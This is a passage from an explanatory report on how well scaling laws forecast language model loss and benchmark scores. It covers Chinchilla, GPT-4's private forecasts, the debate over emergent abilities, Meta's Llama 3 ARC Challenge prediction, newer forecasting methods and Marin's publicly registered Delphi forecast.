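According to the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its excess loss and its limited training text adds 0.132. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.081 and 0.075, which is close to an ideal balance. With the best split between model size and training text, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

The same formula can show what happens to a developer who starts from the best split at 10^21 FLOP and then follows the 2020 advice as the budget grows.

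| Compute | Loss with the best split | Loss with the 2020 split | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.306 | 2.306 | none |
| 10 times more | 2.141 | 2.146 | 9% |
| 100 times more | 2.032 | 2.046 | 30% |
| 1,000 times more | 1.960 | 1.981 | 54% |

Either column of losses, seen alone, would look like a normal scaling law. In the bottom row they differ by only about 1%, but the curve is so shallow that the 2020 recipe wastes more than half of its compute. A scaling law forecasts the loss from one training recipe. The 2020 curve did that quite well, but developers could not learn from it that another recipe would reach the same loss with less than half the compute.

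Smaller mistakes in choosing model size waste much less compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the fixed-budget method, which Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have also used. For each compute budget, the method fits a parabola to the losses of models of different sizes and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not a parabola, so the estimate is slightly off even when the data contain no noise. The error grows when the sizes tested are not centred on the best one. Using data that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, Czech and colleagues found that the method recommended about 60% too many tokens. They calculate that this would waste only 6.5% of the training compute, worth $1.4 million. The waste is small because loss changes little near the best model size, and Gopher was much further from it.

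The rule also covers only how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, leaving out the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Processing a token in use takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so processing about 4.2 trillion tokens in use would take as much compute as training Chinchilla did. A company that expects heavy use is better off training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends, and Czech and colleagues report that developers commonly do this with small and medium-sized models. The largest models often stay close to the rule.

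### Fits that agree until they are extended

The rule is harder to check when studies follow it. If every model in a study gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and text always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) calculates how widely the ratio must vary to separate them. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the paper's test. DeepMind's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. In experiments with small models, fits to designs with more varied ratios predicted unseen runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Most of the failures were mild, however, and a study with a single ratio can still forecast the loss of larger models at that ratio.

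The choice of formula also matters more with a sparse design. *Skaling* restores an interaction between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues included and DeepMind dropped. When the two formulas were fitted to the full grid of one large collection of runs, they had almost the same error at the longest extrapolation, but when they were fitted to a thin, L-shaped selection of those runs, DeepMind's formula did about six times worse.

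Even good data can leave a long extrapolation uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of runs, including DeepMind's, for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They then extended these versions to 300 times the largest training compute, slightly further than the extrapolation to GPT-3. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic versions. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure stopped short of the best possible fit, by 2% to 180%. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold. Forecasts of loss are much less uncertain, again because the curve is shallow, but the full uncertainty applies to estimates of what it will cost to reach a target loss.

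The best split is also uncertain at that distance. Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind's data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, a scale the largest runs have now reached.

Outsiders can rarely make checks like these. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, a detail that helped mislead the field in 2020. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used for a fit had fewer than 50, and the survey found no agreement on how far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted.

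## GPT-4: a private forecast announced with the result

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had forecast the model's loss from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. That extrapolation was much longer than the 270-fold step to GPT-3 or DeepMind's 190-fold step to Chinchilla. OpenAI also said that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, which is closer to what customers pay for. But OpenAI disclosed both forecasts only along with the results, and it withheld most of what an outsider would need to check them.

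### The loss forecast

GPT-4's training run was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI needed a training system that behaved the same way at every scale. The company wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it had rebuilt its training software over two years and trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run", during which it found and fixed some bugs. The loss forecast tested whether the new system scaled predictably.

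The technical report that accompanied the model gives the fitted formula as

L(C) = a·C^b + c

which is the scaling law for compute in different letters, with c as the loss floor and b as a negative exponent. OpenAI took this form from Henighan and colleagues and measured C as a fraction of GPT-4's own compute, so C is 1 for GPT-4 and the forecast is simply a + c.

The test text was code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. Because the code was private, copies were also unlikely to appear in text collected from the web. OpenAI says its staff made the forecast shortly after the run started and used no partial results. If so, it was a genuine forecast, but it came too late to inform the decision to start the run. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the curve as one OpenAI used to decide how to train GPT-4. Staff may well have made similar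 fits earlier, but OpenAI described this one as a test of its training system.

OpenAI claimed "high accuracy" for the forecast without giving a percentage, and its 2023 chart is too coarse to work one out from. Even a small percentage error would matter. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives losses on internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A 2% error in forecasting GPT-4's loss would be 0.018, nearly a quarter of the gap between the two models. The chart's vertical axis covers about five bits per word (one bit is 0.69 in the units used so far), so an error of that size would take up about a two-hundredth of its height, too little for a reader to see.

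Even so, a visible match at this distance is unlikely to be luck. When extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, an error of only 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 10%. The forecasters did have an advantage, because they had already trained GPT-3.5 on the same system at a scale far above the pilot runs. OpenAI did not say whether anyone compared GPT-3.5's loss with the curve, but anyone who did would have known that the curve held for much of the distance.

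OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. This implies that OpenAI did not consider GPT-3's performance accurately predictable in advance, even though GPT-3's loss was close to the published curve.

### From loss to working programs

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and automated tests check the code. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that pass every test.

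OpenAI found that pass rates followed an approximate power law after a change of scale:

−(mean of ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The measure is the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, averaged over the problems, with the sign reversed. Much like loss, it is 0 if the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. The constants α and k are positive and were fitted to the smaller models.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the left-hand side is 3 for the largest pilot model and k is 0.3. That model's typical pass rate is e^(−3), or 5%. The rate rises to 22% with 10 times the compute, 47% with 100 times, and 69% with 1,000 times. A customer would see a nearly useless programmer become a fairly good one, even though the left-hand side follows a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes.

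The formula fails when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Measuring very low pass rates also takes a lot of compute, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts must try each problem tens of thousands of times. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Then it extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

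The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, or 14% of the benchmark. GPT-4's result on that group was very close to the forecast. OpenAI wrote that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems. OpenAI published no charts for those five groups and did not explain the miss.

Two things may explain why the forecast for the easiest problems was too optimistic. First, sorting problems by small models' results puts some into the easiest group partly by luck, which inflates the forecast for that group. Second, the formula has no floor, so it implies that enough compute brings every pass rate to 100%. Even a few failures caused by vague instructions or faulty tests, which more compute won't remove, would matter a great deal near the top of the scale, because the logarithmic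 measure is three times as large for a pass rate of 97% as for one of 99%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later added a floor to a closely related formula and fitted it to open models.

The forecast does not translate directly into a benchmark score either. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass rate of 50%. A model that always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time has the same mean logarithm of the pass rate, but its average pass rate is 62.5%. GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole of HumanEval, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

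The bigger limitation is that the method only forecasts how reliably a large model will do things that small models already manage occasionally. The 15 problems left out were the ones most likely to reveal abilities that only the large model had, and those are the most important abilities to predict for safety. Sampling more answers from the small models can extend the method to harder problems, but not to problems where their true pass rate is effectively zero. Academic researchers later sampled each problem until the model produced a correct answer, and they predicted the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% before training it.

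### A trend that turned round

OpenAI itself reported a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. The task, called hindsight neglect, was one of the winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The model has to judge whether someone made a good decision, given the odds at the time. For example, Ann takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and she happens to win. The bet was still bad, because it loses $88 on average.

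The prompt shows the model several solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can therefore match all the examples by checking only whether the person won, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer about Ann. Larger models are generally better at picking up patterns from a prompt, which may be why they made this mistake more often. In OpenAI's chart, accuracy declines across a series of its earlier models up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 gets almost everything right.

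This does not refute a scaling law in the strict sense, because nobody had fitted a curve and the earlier models came from different generations, with different data and training methods. Google researchers had also recently reported a similar reversal in one of their largest models, so OpenAI had some warning that such trends can reverse. But someone forecasting only from OpenAI's earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly, and the loss curve would not have revealed the mistake.

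The format of the test probably contributes to the problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit until the right one overtakes the wrong one, and then it gets full credit. A small shift in probability, repeated over many similar questions, can move the score from near zero to near 100%. HumanEval has no list of wrong options, which made it a relatively favourable choice for a forecast. (Meta later tried to forecast a multiple-choice score for Llama 3 by way of the loss.)

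### What outsiders could check

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Both forecast charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The exponent of a power law does not depend on the units, so a reader could still measure the points on the charts and refit the curve, much as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. But the reader could not work out how much compute a given improvement takes, or compare the curve with another developer's. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If they are right, the largest pilot run for the loss forecast used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, not much more than the largest run in the study by Kaplan and colleagues.

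Outsiders couldn't properly score their own forecasts of GPT-4's loss because there was no official figure. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* scores one such forecast, a loss of 1.87 per word, against an estimate of about 1.85. It derives that estimate from GPT-4's score of 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions, assuming a straight-line relation between score and loss. The two numbers are close, but the comparison hardly tests the loss forecast because the second is a converted exam score.

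OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, using only information from before the run. It did not publish the registration or say where it was kept. The company spent six months aligning GPT-4 before release, so the forecasts must have been at least six months old when the public first heard of them. OpenAI could have kept the model secret and still made the forecasts verifiable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the forecast file before the run ended. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Once OpenAI released the forecasts after the run, anyone could have used the hash to confirm that they were the originals.

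The missing registration matters mainly because OpenAI could choose which predictions to report. It said that it had accurately predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, but nobody outside the company knows how many others it tried to predict. One success in two attempts would be stronger evidence for its forecasting method than one in twenty.

OpenAI's claim that it predicted GPT-4's loss is nonetheless probably true. Other researchers have since predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from experiments that used 300 times less compute. OpenAI also disclosed the miss on the easiest problems and the hindsight-neglect result, which it could have left out if it wanted to exaggerate. The coding forecast deserves more caution because the published evidence covers only one favourable group of 23 problems.

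### The promise to register forecasts

In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. In the launch announcement, it said it was scaling up its work on methods to give society better guidance about future systems.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a registered forecast of this kind for any later model. Some may exist inside the company, which kept using the same sort of measurement. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team also judged its model by its loss on held-out internal code. But in public, OpenAI described its models' abilities more as things it was discovering than as things it had predicted. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, it wrote that it was "still exploring" the model's capabilities.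 In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described AI development as an experimental process that often surprises the developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

Commercial secrecy is a likely reason the forecast stayed private. Developers usually treat loss measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them shows competitors where it stands. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki nevertheless released the losses of OpenAI's models on internal code, from GPT-3.5 onwards, and proposed that developers agree on limits tied partly to loss.

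This is the closest OpenAI has come to keeping the promise, and it makes one kind of outside comparison possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But OpenAI published its results without any earlier forecasts, so readers still can't check the 2023 claim by comparing GPT-4's loss with the predicted one.

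Pachocki acknowledged that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular levels of loss. For example, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but OpenAI learned this by giving it open problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said more harshly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart.

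The 2026 post contains one forecast about abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds that he doesn't know what they will be. GPT-4 could have proved the HumanEval forecast wrong, because that forecast predicted a result on a specific test. The new forecast gives a range of losses but no task, so it is much closer to the version of the scaling hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called unfalsifiable.

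## Llama 3: forecasting test scores from loss

In July 2024, Meta described an attempt to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a well-known test made up of multiple-choice science questions. Meta based the forecast on the model's loss on the right answers, extrapolating from runs with at most 1/3,800 of the model's compute, and it came close. Researchers still disagree about how often such forecasts can work, because a test score can stay flat as loss falls, then suddenly rise.

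### Abrupt gains on single tasks

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues collected three examples of scores that rose sharply once models reached a certain size. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's models for writing short programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of their programs that worked then rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

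Some of these jumps may look sharper than they are because the models differ so much in size. Brown and colleagues reported that the second-largest GPT-3 model had 13 billion parameters. The largest was 13 times that size, so the results can't show whether addition improved suddenly or steadily between the two.

Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a seasonal average and performance on a single task to the weather on one day. Loss averages over all the test text, and any one task is a tiny part of that. Suppose a model can acquire 100 skills, each going from absent to perfect at its own level of compute, with these levels spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. The average score then rises 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, although no single skill improves gradually. Extending this trend correctly predicts that the next tenfold increase will bring 20 more skills, but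 not which ones.

### The dispute over scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. They concluded that extrapolating smaller models' scores could not predict such an ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of Word in Context, which tests whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Nothing in the earlier scores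 had indicated that more scale would be enough.

The thresholds also differed between model families. Performance on a set of arithmetic problems began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and at about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA. So one developer's threshold is only a rough guide for another.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns credit only if every token in it is right. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

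accuracy ≈ p^n

while the average number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p). The table shows both measures for an answer that takes ten steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

From 50% to 90%, each row removes one more error, but the last column barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, models in the first two rows would more likely than not score zero and seem to lack the ability.

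Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also looked at the BIG-bench tasks that an earlier list had labelled emergent. More than 92% of those cases appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they deliberately created a jump in small networks that reproduce images. The networks improved smoothly, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted an image as reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff.

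Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the right answers was already improving while the scores were still flat. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain emergence, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

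The addition results look far less abrupt on a logarithmic measure like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding forecast. Suppose that the GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right. The negative logarithm of the success rate is then 4.6 for that model and 2.5 for the one with 13 billion. Extending a straight line through these two points, on logarithmic axes, gives a predicted score of 72% for the 175-billion-parameter model. If the smallest of the three models got 0.5% right instead, the prediction is 81%. The largest model actually scored 80%. This calculation was made in hindsight, and two points are too few for a reliable forecast. But it suggests that the jump was consistent with a regular trend, which forecasters could have seen only by measuring very low success rates precisely.

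There are also good objections to the scoring explanation. Partial credit may measure the wrong thing, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who needs it. The useful ability could still arrive abruptly while partial credit rises smoothly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also questions the statistics. Part of the 2023 analysis relied on an "emergence score", which divides the total gain by the typical gain from one model to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

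Other researchers found abrupt changes even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU and a similar benchmark began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained to do addition that differed only in the random numbers used in training. It scored each model by its loss on the token it predicted worst, a continuous measure, and the results still fell into two clusters. If large models behave this way too, the outcome of a single expensive run depends partly on chance, and a forecast can at best give the probability of each outcome.

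Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be mirages, but wrote that they were not claiming language models can't have any. Their argument is well supported for arithmetic and other exact-match tasks. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, as some of the same researchers later found. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* tracks individual questions through each stage of scoring, mainly using ARC Challenge, the test Meta used, as its example. The log-probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. After the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation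 further. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed out the jumps in LaMDA's results in the 2023 paper, did not restore it.

### Meta's forecast, step by step

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first forecasts the log-probability of the right answer, the most predictable of these quantities, and then converts that forecast into a test score.

1. Meta trained pilot models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each compute budget, it picked out the model size with the lowest loss.
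2. It measured how much probability these best models gave to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, expressed as a normalised negative log-probability. This is a kind of loss, restricted to the right answers. Meta fitted a straight line relating it to the logarithm of training compute and extended the line to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget for the large model.
3. It plotted accuracy against the same negative log-probability and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The pilot models were too weak to show the upper part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute.
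4. It read off the accuracy that the sigmoid gives at the value predicted by the line.

In an invented example, the largest pilot has a negative log-probability of 0.80 on the right answers, and this value falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase in compute. A model with 3,800 times the pilot's compute should reach 0.442. Suppose the sigmoid starts at 25% (the score from guessing among four options), has its midpoint at a negative log-probability of 0.70, and gives the pilot a score of 45%. The large model should then score about 95%.

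An error in the line can affect a nearer forecast more than a farther one. If the true fall is 0.09 per tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.10, the forecast for the large model is 2.0 points too high. For a model with only 30 times the pilot's compute, the same error makes the forecast 2.7 points too high, because that model lands on the steep part of the sigmoid. The curve flattens near the top, so errors in the first step have less effect on the forecast score there. A small miss in points is therefore weak evidence of how well the forecaster predicted the underlying probabilities.

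Meta extrapolated the line by a factor of about 3,800, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, which it rounded up to four. It extrapolated the sigmoid less far because it included the Llama 2 models in that fit. Those models had different training data and a different tokeniser, so including them assumes that the same loss on the right answers means the same accuracy in both families. Meta wrote that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, and showed the error on a chart without giving a number.

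A test score is a more useful target than total loss, and the forecast extrapolates a long way. The method also allows a forecast before training begins, although Meta published this one together with the result. Anyone can run ARC Challenge on the finished model, because Meta released it. But Meta showed the forecast for only one benchmark, and readers can't tell how many others it tried or how those turned out. OpenAI's coding forecast has the same weakness, because OpenAI charted it for only one group of problems.

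The pilots influenced Meta's choice of model size. They suggested 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. Meta also used small models to predict how a large one would perform on different mixtures of training data. These predictions only have to rank the mixtures correctly, so they can be useful even if every predicted score is too low.

Extrapolating from a small model would have overestimated the large one in at least one respect, though. When Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, its scores on those benchmarks improved by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

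### How regular are the trends?

Meta's method can work on other benchmarks only if a stable curve links score to loss. A 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues found such a curve on only 18 of 46 tasks and showed that the link depends on details that seem minor. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another collection of models, where three showed a different trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one collection but followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one collection showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

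Even the text used to measure the loss matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. A curve that converts loss into a score therefore holds only for the text used to measure the loss, and may not carry over to a model trained on different data.

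Lourie and colleagues, however, sorted curves by shape and did not fit them to small models to predict larger ones, so 18 out of 46 is not a success rate for forecasts. Some of the irregular curves may become regular at larger scales, since the second collection stopped at 1 billion parameters and weak models often score near chance. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and hoped that better techniques would overcome the problems.

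### Four attempts to do better

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple skip the loss altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fit accuracy directly to compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0. Although it has only two constants, this formula gives an S-shaped curve. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. Its average error on held-out larger models was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

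Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct formula with two-step methods like Meta's. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers explain that errors in the first step carry over into the second. This is the best evidence against Meta's approach, but their largest held-out run had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Meta extrapolated by a factor more than 500 times as large. Meta may have done well because the Llama 2 models supplied the top of its curve, or because ARC Challenge happened to suit the method. The two results don't settle which approach is better for extrapolations as large as a major investment requires.

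Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs by other researchers, each scored on 66 tasks as training went on. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities on individual tokens, and it predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve based on loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

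Much of the improvement seems to come from using the early scores. On ARC Challenge, the S-shaped curve was off by 3.2 points, a version of the network given only earlier scores was off by 1.6, and the full network was off by 1.4. The network also gives ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and these contained 77.6%. But it extrapolates only from the first fifth of a run to the end, at most a fivefold increase in compute, so a developer could use it to stop a disappointing run early but not to decide whether to start one.

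In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the best score that developers can currently reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of one model. They used results from thousands of models that had received further training after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should score below. When they tested the curves on models released in the following months, the share scoring below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four benchmarks.

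Mathematics was the clear exception. Its ceiling kept rising, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. Pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics, where later training adds more. Forecasts based on pretraining compute will therefore go out of date fastest in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared old and new models only within the same range of compute, so their results show how well a ceiling lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

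All these methods work poorly when the small models score close to zero. In one case, the two smallest models of a family scored so low on a mathematics competition that a standard curve predicted almost 100% for the largest, which actually scored 12%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the models enough help that even weak ones get some answers right. The help might be part of a worked solution, or a stronger model that has seen the solution and influences the choice of each token. The method fits one surface to scores measured at different levels of compute and help, then uses it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

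The researchers' main test used Delphi, an open family of pretrained models built for studying scaling. They used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to estimate the GSM8K score of one trained with 10^23 FLOP, and came within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced its error only to 12 points. The researchers' error grew to 6.6 points when they gave the same kind of hints but fitted only models with at most 0.03% of the large model's compute. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

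This is the best published result for a long extrapolation on a hard test, though the researchers made the estimate after the large model existed. The method also requires repeated pilot runs. With only one run at most of the compute budgets, the average error over a range of fits on the Delphi models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

| Work | What it predicted | Extrapolation in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
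| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC Challenge score | 3,800 times | slightly too low, no figure given |
| Krajewski and colleagues | scores on 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | scores on 66 tasks later in the same run | up to 5 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | best reachable scores on 6 benchmarks | none, only later models | coverage within 2 points on 4 of 6 |
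| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score | 1,000 times | within 3 points |

The forecasts with errors of about 2 points cover many tasks but extrapolate only a short way, while each of the two long extrapolations in the table covers a single test. None of these studies has shown an error of a few points on dozens of benchmarks chosen in advance over a thousandfold increase in compute, which is the kind of evidence a company planning a much larger model would need.

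### Averages, familiar tests and new abilities

Average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Lourie and colleagues took their 46 tasks from a 2024 paper by Gadre and colleagues, who had also found single tasks hard to predict but saw a clearer trend in the combined results. Scores on different tasks jump and dip at different scales, so these changes partly cancel out in an average, as in the example of the 100 skills. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a larger model will be better overall without knowing which tasks it will improve on.

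Forecasts for a single familiar test can also work well, provided that the small models already score above chance and the training recipe stays the same. Results on related tests also help. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models and found that three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in eight common benchmarks. They used these measures to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, with a curve fitted only to weaker models. With so many models to compare, they also found that several abilities others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve. But the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own results on the common benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before training without first forecasting those results.

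New abilities remain the hardest to forecast. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues could say only that these were candidates for future emergence. Many abilities have no test at all, and Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until someone gives a model the right input. Hints can turn a score of zero into a usable trend, but only if a test exists and every problem in it has a correct solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve, because the problems must have verified solutions and still be too hard for current models.

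## Delphi: forecasts registered in public

In 2026 an open research project called Marin published a prediction of a large model's loss before training it, something OpenAI had said in 2023 it planned to do. Will Held and the Marin community trained a family of small models called Delphi, fitted a scaling law to their losses, and used it to forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

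Outsiders can check that claim because the project works in public. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) explains that Marin logs the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements of its experiments. Marin has also released the Delphi models and the numbers behind its charts. The team has only ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

The pilot runs used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, reanalysed 81 of them and used seven larger runs to test forecasts. Three of the larger runs used 10^21 FLOP and three used 10^22, and the runs in each group of three differed only in their random seed (the random numbers used in training). The seventh, the 25-billion-parameter model, was trained on 628 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the compute of the largest pilot. That extrapolation was slightly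 longer than the one to GPT-3 and far shorter than the one OpenAI described for GPT-4.

Marin says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted, but this figure compares that run with the largest pilot alone. The 81 pilots together could have used up to a quarter of the predicted run's compute, not counting thousands of tuning runs.

### Settings that change with size

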